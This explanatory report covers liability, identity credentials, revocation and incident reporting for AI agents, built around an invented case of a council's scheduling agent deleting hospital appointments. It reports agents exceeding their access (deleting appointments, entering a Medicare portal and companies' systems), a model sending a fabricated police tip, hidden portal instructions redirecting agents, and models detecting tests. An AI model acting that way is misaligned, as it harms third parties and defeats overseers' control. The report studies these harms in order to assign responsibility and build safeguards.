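The resident can claim compensation from a controller or processor whose breach of the GDPR harmed her, even though she has no contract with the supplier or the developer. She has to prove the breach, the damage and the causal link between them. The hospital, however, cannot use her rights to recover the cost of repairing its calendar.

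### Voluntary guidance and compulsory audits

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary. It encourages organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Companies that ignore it are still subject to Singapore's ordinary rules on contracts, negligence and personal data. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires the companies within its scope to be audited.

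IMDA can revise its advice faster than a legislature can amend a statute, which is useful while agents are changing quickly. An audit requirement gives outsiders more reason to believe that somebody has checked at least the company's own records.

### Negligence and the "autonomous AI" defence

Someone harmed by a stranger usually sues for negligence. They must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage by that failure. This is hard to show with a new technology because courts have had few chances to decide what a reasonable developer or deployer would do.

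In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps of this kind. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Claims based on fault therefore depend on the law of each member state.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) made a smaller change, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the developer, the integrator and the deployer.

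The bar is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts notes. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. A developer could not argue that the model, rather than the developer, caused the harm, but it could argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, which is close to the same argument. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The statute also creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant must still prove negligence or find another legal basis for the claim.

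### The revised Product Liability Directive

Product liability claims do not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a claimant to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Software counts as a product, and it is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether software is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

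Several of the directive's rules suit agents well. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but it loses this defence if the defect came from a software update within its control. It also cannot exclude its liability by contract, or reduce what it owes the injured person because a third party contributed to the harm.

The directive also eases the burden of proof. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

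But only individuals, not organisations, can claim under the directive, so a hospital could not claim for a ruined calendar. Individuals can recover losses from death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states had to adopt them by 9 December. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), apparently written before Germany's act came out, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 other states having started and 13 having reported no significant progress. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

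A person injured in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. They would have to rely on existing national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

National versions will also differ despite the aim of uniform rules. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presumptions, making the test easier for claimants to meet. Germany lets courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, had doubted at a parliamentary hearing in April whether a national legislature had the power to do this. A defendant could raise the same doubt in court.

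The UK is moving more slowly. In October 2026, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability law. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the final report is due in late 2027, after which the government will decide whether to legislate.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the principal did something to create that belief.

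Both ideas are relevant to the purchasing agent that accepted a $14,000 offer after its company had cut its limit to $10,000. A cut to a human buyer's limit usually takes effect only when the buyer has notice of it, so a human buyer might still have had actual authority. Even if the buyer lacked that authority, the company had presented the buyer to sellers as its representative, and a seller who reasonably relied on that could probably enforce the deal. Publishing the limit would defeat the seller's argument but weaken the company's bargaining position.

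Software is not a person, however, so it cannot be an agent in this legal sense. Courts can often reach a similar result by treating its messages as the company's own, and most US states have a statute that allows electronic agents to form contracts without a person reviewing each one. The company would therefore probably be bound, although the seller's case would be weaker if the price or terms were so strange that no honest buyer would have agreed to them.

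Agency law is less helpful when an agent causes damage. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. Under it, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later approved it. A principal is also liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising the agent. If the council never authorised its agent to delete hospital appointments, the hospital would have to rely on the negligence rule.

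Under a simple application of agency law, a deployer could reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that liability often depends on how much control the principal had. California's statute blocks the crudest version of the defence that the deployer lacked control.

### Kolt's case for new rules

Kolt, a law professor, uses agency law to examine how people have controlled human agents, but he does not claim that it applies directly to AI. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement all work poorly on AI agents.

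Employers use bonuses and penalties because employees care about money. An AI agent has no bank account, and giving it a financial interest of its own would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Kolt adds that incentives address disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause harm because they cannot do a task well.

Monitoring agents is hard because they work faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. If a person had to check every step, the buyer would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same weaknesses. When monitoring reveals a problem, somebody still has to act on it.

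Enforcement usually relies on dismissal, legal penalties or loss of reputation. Fines and prison do not deter software, and switching off an agent can disrupt important work that depends on it.

The 2026 incidents support much of this, especially the point about monitoring, since OpenAI had alerts about its agents but let the evaluations continue. The incidents fit Kolt's contrast between disloyalty and incompetence less well, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was neither disloyal nor incompetent.

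Kolt's argument about incentives applies to agents, not to the companies behind them. A fine can't deter a model, but it can persuade the developer to test more carefully. Kolt accepts this, and his proposals, organised around the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability, are largely about companies and regulators.

Inclusivity means that an agent should not serve its user's goals at everyone else's expense. The councils' triple-booking agents would violate this principle. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them.

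For visibility, he draws on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which defines the term as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper discusses measures such as agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It also covers agents that a company uses only internally, which the OpenAI tests later showed to be important.

Kolt suggests deciding liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. This would tend to make the developer liable for a fault in the model and the deployer liable for permissions that were too broad. He questions whether liability should stop at foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. He also warns that if specialised agents are held to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might avoid making them and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for safety. The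 council's scheduler, a specialised product from a small integrator, is an example of this concern.

### One harm, three possible defendants

In this invented case, the integrator launches its scheduling agent in Germany in January 2027, and the council buys it. In March, the developer replaces the underlying model. The integrator has agreed to accept such updates and runs a few test bookings, which all succeed.

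The old model only added entries to the hospital's calendar. The new model also removes entries that look like duplicates. Over one weekend, the agent deletes 60 outpatient appointments, using a login that allows it to edit the calendar. The hospital spends €40,000 rebuilding the calendar and contacting patients. One patient misses a blood test, so nobody notices that her dose of a blood thinner is too high, and she needs emergency treatment.

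The patient can use the new product liability rules, but the hospital has to rely mainly on negligence. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the hospital might have to persuade a court that deleting its data damaged its property, or that the council owed it a special duty.

| Claim | What to prove against the developer | What to prove against the integrator | What to prove against the council |
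|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: product liability | The new model was defective, made the agent defective and caused the injury | The agent was defective and caused the injury | Usually no claim, unless the council built or substantially modified the agent |
| Patient or hospital: negligence | It released the model without reasonable testing, and this caused the loss | It accepted the update carelessly or gave the agent needless power to delete | It chose, configured or supervised the agent carelessly |
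| The same negligence claim in California | As above, and the developer cannot blame the AI's autonomy | As above, and the integrator cannot blame the AI's autonomy | As above, and the council cannot blame the AI's autonomy |
| Agency rules, applied by analogy | Seldom useful, since the agent was not acting for the developer | Seldom useful, unless the agent was also acting for the integrator | The deletions fell within the agent's authority, or the council supervised it carelessly |

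The hospital's log shows that the council's login deleted the entries, but if an officer shares that login with the agent, the log does not show which of them did it. The integrator's or developer's tool-call logs could settle this. If neither kept them, the hospital might lose its case before reaching the question of fault.

Next, the claimant has to show that the update caused the deletions. An expert could repeat the weekend's task many times with the old and new models. If the old model deleted nothing in 200 attempts and the new one deleted appointments in 14, the update would be the likely cause. But a fair comparison needs the calendar as it stood on Friday, the council's emails, the integrator's instructions and tools, and both models. Four organisations hold those materials, and the developer may have retired the old model.

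German courts can order a defendant to compile existing information, and they can order the council to produce records even if the patient has not sued it. A&O Shearman notes that third parties can refuse to reveal their trade secrets, and that a third party's failure to disclose evidence does not create a presumption of a defect. A defendant that withholds evidence risks that presumption, so the patient has good reason to sue the developer as well as the integrator.

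If no log was kept, a court cannot order anyone to produce one, and the patient would need to show that a defect was likely and ask the court to presume that there was one. Breaching a mandatory safety rule can also create a presumption of a defect, but the AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems and do not start until December 2027. Treating the scheduler as low-risk therefore leaves her with fewer records and one less way to prove her case.

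If she gets that far, the integrator cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent was safe in January, because the integrator accepted the March update. The developer can argue that the integrator's design was at fault, for example because a scheduling agent did not need to delete anything. Both could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to sustain if a test on a copy of a full calendar would have revealed it.

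The launch date could also change the result. If the integrator had first sold the agent in 2025, the old rules would normally apply. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says that a substantial modification or update made after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them. A court would have to decide whether replacing the model was enough to do that.

The hospital would find negligence easiest to prove against the council, because it can identify the council's login and examine its permissions. But the council may have acted reasonably. It had no say in the model update, and its tests before launch would not have revealed the problem. The integrator looks more careless because it made only a few test bookings, but the hospital may not obtain the records of those tests. Germany's new disclosure rules apply to product liability claims, which the hospital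 cannot bring.

### Strict or fault-based liability

Strict liability suits the patient's claim in this example. She could not have prevented the accident, and she would struggle to show what careful testing of a new model looks like. The developer and the integrator could have tested for deletions, and they can spread the cost of compensation over many customers. Strict liability also gives them a reason to prevent harm even where a court might not yet recognise their conduct as careless.

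The directive still leaves room for argument about what counts as a defect. Every agent makes some booking errors, so if this one wrongly deletes one appointment in 100,000 tasks, a court might conclude that people are not entitled to expect better. Deleting 60 in a weekend looks much more like a malfunction. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so early cases may depend heavily on expert evidence about how similar agents perform.

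At the Bundestag hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said that the draft went further than EU law required and protected trade secrets too weakly. He warned that this could make products more expensive. The Bundestag later added an expert procedure for protecting trade secrets, which addresses part of his criticism. His prediction about prices is plausible, but nobody can check it yet.

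Small integrators have more reason to worry than small deployers. The council is not normally a manufacturer under the directive, but the integrator may owe the patient full compensation and then have to recover a share from a much larger developer. Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software maker's component can agree not to recover compensation from that software maker. This helps small companies that supply large ones, but the council's integrator is a small company that builds on a large company's model.

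If deployers were strictly liable as well, the hospital could claim from the council without having to establish what went wrong inside the agent. But a small charity that used the same agent could face a ruinous claim for a fault it had no way of finding. Fault-based liability suits deployers better, since it encourages them to restrict permissions and supervise the agent without making them liable for faults in the developer's model. However, it may leave an organisation in the hospital's position uncompensated. Much of this problem would be solved if developers and integrators were strictly liable for damage to other organisations' data, although they would then face much larger claims.

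Insurance can make either system workable, but agents that share a model are hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 small companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a €50,000 claim. It expects about ten claims a year, costing €500,000. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If the risk instead comes entirely from a faulty update that affects all 1,000 companies at once, the average annual cost is the same, but about once in 100 years the insurer owes €50 million.

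Real portfolios will fall between these extremes. An insurer can protect itself by limiting how many of its customers use the same model, capping its payments or excluding AI altogether. It can also require logs, narrow permissions and staged updates before offering cover, which might improve small companies' practices faster than a regulator could. But if it excludes AI, strict liability may give the patient a valid claim against an integrator that cannot pay.

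The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable company is insolvent. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations told the Bundestag that a compensation fund should be set up if experience showed a need, and that taxpayers should not finance it. When the Bundestag passed the new act, it made a non-binding request that the government examine a privately financed fund and whether the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers should have to carry liability insurance. The European Commission must review the directive by December 2030, including how easily companies can obtain product liability insurance.

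## How can agents be traced, stopped and reported across organisations?

In the liability example, the hospital could lose its case because nobody logged what deleted its appointments. To trace an agent's action across organisations, investigators need an identifier for the agent, a credential stating what it may do and for whom, a signed record from each organisation, and a reference number that links the records. Organisations can build the identifier and credential from existing standards, but no common system yet links their records. Even perfect tracing would do little for the hospital if nobody stopped the agent or told the hospital what had happened.

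### Identifying an agent and its principal

A model's name does not identify an individual agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes two agents from the same release that share a hash of the model's weights, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model. The paper calls the hash a partial identifier because it narrows a search to a group of agents but not to a single one. If two councils use the same scheduling product, for example, the hash cannot show which council's agent booked a visit.

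*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance, or running copy, of a system. Under the scheme in *Visibility into AI Agents*, the deployer attaches the identifier to selected outputs with the developer's help. An "agent card" can add details, which for the council's scheduler might include the integrator's name and an emergency phone number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds that an identifier could link sub-agents to the agent that started them and let others act against the specific agent causing harm. The hospital could then block the council's scheduler without blocking every agent that uses the same model.

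Other organisations also need to check whose agent an identifier refers to, since anybody can type "council scheduler 7" into a form. They can do this with digital signatures. The council signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, confirms that the public key belongs to the council. The council can then sign a statement that scheduler 7 is its agent.

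*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents, so logs cannot show whether the person or the agent acted. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, and the user could reply with a password. The protocol warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

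### What a delegation credential states

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an outside organisation should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action it is attempting. A delegation credential puts this information into a signed file. For a rail fitting, the council might issue one with these contents:

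- Issued by: the council, for an officer whose name it keeps on file
- Issued to: scheduler 7
- Task reference: R-4471
- Valid at: the supplier's portal only
- Permission: book one rail fitting
- Expires: Monday, 17:00

A second credential, for the hospital's calendar, would let the agent add one entry but not delete any. When the agent presents the first credential, the portal checks the council's signature, then checks that the time and requested action are within the credential's limits. It refuses the booking if any check fails.

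South and colleagues say this can work much like letting a calendar app read your appointments. Many such apps rely on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another service within set limits, without the user's password. But many OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so the thieves who took Drift's tokens could use them. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, an addition to OAuth, makes the sender prove that it also holds a particular private key, which makes a stolen token much less useful.

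The sample credential leaves out the officer's condition that the ward must first confirm the discharge. The council could include it by using another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions than older tokens. If the calendar credential had allowed only "provisional" entries, the hospital's system could have rejected the word "confirmed", but someone would first have had to turn the officer's sentence into that rule.

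### Reconstructing a disputed booking

Suppose the agent makes the Wednesday booking described earlier. The fitter finds the house empty because the resident is still in hospital, and the supplier bills the council €90. The council refuses to pay because its officer asked for Thursday. Hospital staff are also annoyed because they had ordered transport for a patient who was not ready to leave.

Each organisation has signed a record of its own part under the reference R-4471.

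| Record | What it shows for Monday |
|---|---|
| Council | 14:02: an officer's email asks for Thursday, if the ward confirms. 14:03: the council issues two credentials to scheduler 7. |
| Developer | 14:04: the model reads the email and asks for Thursday slots. 14:05: it learns that there are none and requests Wednesday. 14:06: it writes "confirmed" for the calendar, but its input at this step no longer includes the email. |
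| Supplier | 14:04: the portal offers no Thursday slot. 14:05: it accepts a valid credential and books Wednesday at 10:00. |
| Hospital | 14:06: scheduler 7 adds "rail fitting, Wednesday 10:00, confirmed". 15:20: a nurse opens the entry. 15:31: the nurse orders transport. |

These records establish most of the facts. The officer did ask for Thursday, but the supplier has a good case for its €90 because it accepted a valid credential that did not limit the day. The agent never checked with the ward. The officer's condition was in the model's first input but missing from its last, which suggests the integrator is responsible, since its software selects what the model receives at each step. The council can take both complaints to the integrator with evidence.

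Without the developer's record, the other three still show what the officer wanted, what the agent booked and what the nurse did, but not why the agent wrote "confirmed". The integrator's software may have dropped the condition, the model may have received it but not applied it, or someone may have hidden an instruction in the portal for agents to mark every visit as confirmed. Each explanation implicates a different party, and the council can no longer prove any of them. Rerunning the task would show what the agent tends to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did that Monday.

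Signatures make these records harder to dispute, but they don't guarantee that the records are true or complete. The supplier's signature proves that someone with the supplier's private key signed that exact record and that nobody has changed it since. The supplier could still sign a false record saying the fitter went to the house, leave out an embarrassing record, or use a clock that runs ten minutes slow.

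Records from organisations with opposing interests can expose some of these problems. If the developer's log shows a request for Wednesday and the supplier's log shows the same request arriving, neither organisation can easily invent another version. Exchanging signed receipts at the time strengthens the evidence. A receipt containing a hash of the agent's request shows what the supplier received, and it must have been created after the request, even if the clocks are wrong. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed approval to the contents of one transaction and returns a receipt.

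The shared reference is the easiest part of the scheme to implement, since almost any booking system has a notes field that could hold it. It should be a new random number for each task. A resident's patient number would also connect the records, but it would let the supplier link all of her visits.

### What exists, what is in draft and what is only proposed

| Part | In use or ready to use | Draft or early work | Proposed |
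|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software inside an organisation | WIMSE, which extends this across several systems; agent authenticators tied to users, from the FIDO standards body | Instance identifiers and agent cards that strangers can check |
| Delegation | OAuth 2.0 tokens with narrow permissions and short lives | Transaction Tokens, which carry limits along a chain of agents | A fresh check of the principal's authority before every action |
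| Records | Each organisation's own logs | A possible update to NIST's guidance on logs | Signed records joined across organisations |
| Stopping | Cancelling access to one's own systems | Common methods for revoking agents' keys | Revocation that reaches every organisation involved |

Payments have more developed protocols for agents than most other fields. Besides Google's protocol, OpenAI and Stripe have one that standardises checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. A shop could use these protocols to check who authorised a purchase, but they do not cover systems outside payments, such as a hospital calendar.

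NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. In a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for a single task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops standards for logging in, answered a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. It said that the identity systems organisations have installed offer less detailed control than people expect.

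After receiving more than 600 responses to the concept paper, NIST published ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat every agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

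A NIST practice guide with worked examples should follow laboratory demonstrations, but Galluzzo (2026) still called the demonstration project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract for a talk on 10 November. The council can require short-lived credentials with narrow permissions in its next contract, but it cannot yet ask for a product that follows NIST's guide to agent identity, because the guide is not finished.

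### Who can stop the agent

The council can withdraw the agent's credentials, and the integrator can shut down its software. The developer can stop serving the model to the integrator, though this might also cut off dozens of other councils. The supplier and the hospital can cancel the agent's access to their own systems. Each of these steps is quick, but if the hospital blocks the agent at 2 am, the agent may keep filling the supplier's diary until another organisation acts.

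A withdrawn credential remains a risk until every system that accepts it has been notified. The portal can check with the council's server before each booking that the credential is still valid, which gives a current answer but fails when the server is down. Alternatively, the council can send a cancellation to each system, which requires a complete list of those systems and a person or program at each one to act on the message.

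Existing guidance covers part of this. In September 2026, NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that cloud providers must issue tokens securely, customers must review permissions, and the two need to coordinate when they revoke access. A provider and its customer can arrange this coordination in their contract, but the integrator and the hospital have no contract with each other.

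The same limit appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published on 16 October. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to revoke credentials "under the organization's control" during an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points to that phrase and concludes that other organisations have to revoke any access they themselves granted. The hospital would therefore need to know which logins belong to agents before anything goes wrong.

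### What a short credential life costs

A credential can expire without anyone sending a message. If it lasts five minutes and the council stops renewing it, every system will refuse it within five minutes, even if its operators haven't heard of the problem. A faulty agent that makes two changes a minute could make at most ten more in that time, compared with 120 if the credential lasted an hour.

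Short-lived credentials make agents less reliable because each renewal can fail. During an eight-hour task, an agent with five-minute credentials needs 95 renewals. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 9 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the seven renewals that one-hour credentials need. Automatic retries fix most isolated failures, but they don't help when the server that issues the credentials goes down. A 20-minute outage would stop every agent using five-minute credentials, but only about a third of those using one-hour credentials if their expiry times were spread evenly.

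The council could reasonably use five-minute credentials for changing the hospital's calendar and one-hour credentials for searching the supplier's free slots, because a search does little damage. If a check fails, the calendar should refuse the change and the agent should pass the task to a person.

*Provable Authority* proposes a stricter system that rechecks the principal's authority before each action. This would have caught the purchasing agent that was still using an old spending limit. The system looks up the current limit, checks that its evidence is recent and reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential. The lookup and reservation must happen in one step, because otherwise two agents could each see €15,000 left in a budget and each spend €10,000 of it. So far this is only a design, and like any live check, it makes the agent depend on one more system staying up.

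### Named override authority

Technical means of stopping an agent are of little use if nobody has the authority to use them. Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, makes this case about US federal agencies in Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*. Even after a system has passed legal review and met every procurement requirement, staff may suspect that colleagues are using it outside the assumptions behind its approval. Sidney argues that someone then needs explicit authority to halt the system or narrow its use without first going through legal, technical and managerial reviews.

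He also wants agencies to record who approved a system, what limits they set, what changed and who chose to keep relying on it. Contracts should give agencies the logs, change notices and rights of intervention that the person in charge would need. His article is an opinion piece and offers no cases, but OpenAI's decision to let an evaluation continue after its June alert fits his argument.

Few agencies seem to have an override officer. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials, and only one mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. The researchers also found that well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, so there is reason to doubt that many agencies will appoint one unprompted.

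Sidney does not consider the harm caused by stopping a system by mistake. If the council's officer halts the scheduler for a day, some residents may stay in hospital longer. The officer should therefore be able to suspend only the agent's access to the calendar, while the agent continues to book fitters, and staff should practise taking over by phone. The *Key Practices* similarly recommend deciding on responses in advance, automating some of them and running drills. But the officer has authority only over the council's own systems, so the hospital needs a named person too.

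### Telling the organisations affected

The *Key Practices* come closer than any other US federal guidance to a rule for warning unrelated organisations. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they say an organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders. It should also meet its legal reporting duties, then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the National Security Agency. The *Key Practices* also suggest setting up a channel for reports from outsiders, so that a hospital that noticed strange entries could alert the developer first.

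These practices are voluntary. The National Law Review article, written by a law firm, predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If that happens, a hospital suing for negligence could cite a developer's failure to follow them.

The definition of an incident covers only significant actions that break the operator's controls and that nobody, including an attacker, instructed the agent to take. If the agent deletes 60 appointments because it misjudges which are duplicates, the event would probably qualify. The same deletion would not qualify if the agent was following a command somebody hid in the supplier's portal, although it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. This distinction helps researchers study how agents misbehave on their own, but it doesn't help in deciding whom to warn, because the hospital loses the same 60 appointments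 in both cases.

When notice comes late, evidence can also be lost. The TechRadar article says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, which would leave at most 18 days to find the log. Services Australia would have had six or seven days, depending on which time zone's dates are used. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been deleted by then.

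The article's author sells security services, so he has an interest in persuading companies to monitor more, but his arithmetic is correct. He also counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number at more than 80 by his own tally, which depends partly on his judgement of what counts as a case. His advice to keep logs for longer is sound, though a hospital has privacy reasons to delete them. It could keep the agent's identifier, the task reference, the time and the type of action for a year, and delete the contents sooner.

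Shared incident records would let people recognise a fault that looks like bad luck in any one place. If three councils each report that their scheduler began removing duplicate appointments in the same week of March, the developer's update is an obvious possible cause. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without any attack, and to examine what organisations should log and share. The plan sets no deadlines. Participants in the workshop behind it noted that the prompts and tool records investigators want can contain sensitive information that organisations are supposed to protect.

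### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outsiders usually have to trust a developer's account of its own agents. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to employees'. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test of a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months. It adds that many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may detect that it is being tested. The Hugging Face breach supports the point about internal use, since it involved a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had a commercial interest in the argument.

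Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, says six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

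Other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that critics worry because the companies choose their own evaluators. A developer could drop an evaluator who was too critical. METR's right to contest redactions openly is a useful protection, but it lasts only as long as the arrangement does.

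On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, and called this a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed that month. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, but considers Altman's earlier promise much stronger than those commitments.

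Embedded evaluators could tell the public whether a developer missed an alert or delayed a notification, and the Medicare case shows why that would be valuable. They would help much less in the dispute over the Wednesday booking. METR's access to Anthropic excludes customer data, so under similar terms an evaluator could not read the one record that explained the word "confirmed". Protecting customers' data from evaluators is right, but the council therefore still needs its own contractual right to that record.

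### Privacy, registries and agents that never register

A system that can trace every agent can also be used to monitor the people who use them. A shop or government department could assemble a detailed history of a person's errands if each agent's identifier named its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that identifiers could also let attackers target particular agents and their users. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that naming the user may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent deals with critical infrastructure.

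The council can meet most of this concern by naming itself in the credential and keeping the officer's name in its own files, which can be opened if there is a dispute. A public body has little claim to anonymity when it edits a hospital's calendar, but a resident whose agent compares prices for a shower seat has a much stronger claim. The shop seldom needs to know anything more than that it will be paid.

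Whoever runs a registry of agents gains power over them and could charge high fees, refuse competitors or record who looks up whom. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* favours decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner can generate with cryptography and which are unique without any central provider. They prevent two agents from having the same name but don't establish trust, because a fraudster can generate as many as they like. Somebody still has to vouch that a particular identifier belongs to the council. Several competing certificate authorities could do that, as they already do for websites, so that no single one could shut the council out.

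Incompatible standards are a more immediate problem. A small fitting company is unlikely to support several identity schemes for a few bookings made by agents. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. NIST plans to pass the findings of its project to standards bodies, which should help eventually. In the meantime, the council, the supplier and the hospital can use the same random reference number.

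The hardest case is an agent that never registers. Perplexity chose not to have its shopping assistant identify itself to Amazon, and an agent that breaks into a system is even less likely to present a credential. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an organisation can require identifiers if it deals only with agents, or meets agents only through particular channels, but that this is harder if people use the same service. NIST similarly notes that consumers' agents may be indistinguishable from the people whose passwords they use.

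A hospital can require a credential from every agent that edits its calendar, because it issues all the logins. But the operator of a public website, such as the Medicare statistics portal, cannot ask every visitor to prove their identity without shutting out people who have a right to read it. The operator can leave the published pages open to all, require a verified identity for any other access, and treat an unidentified visitor who keeps trying closed pages as a possible intruder, whether human or machine.
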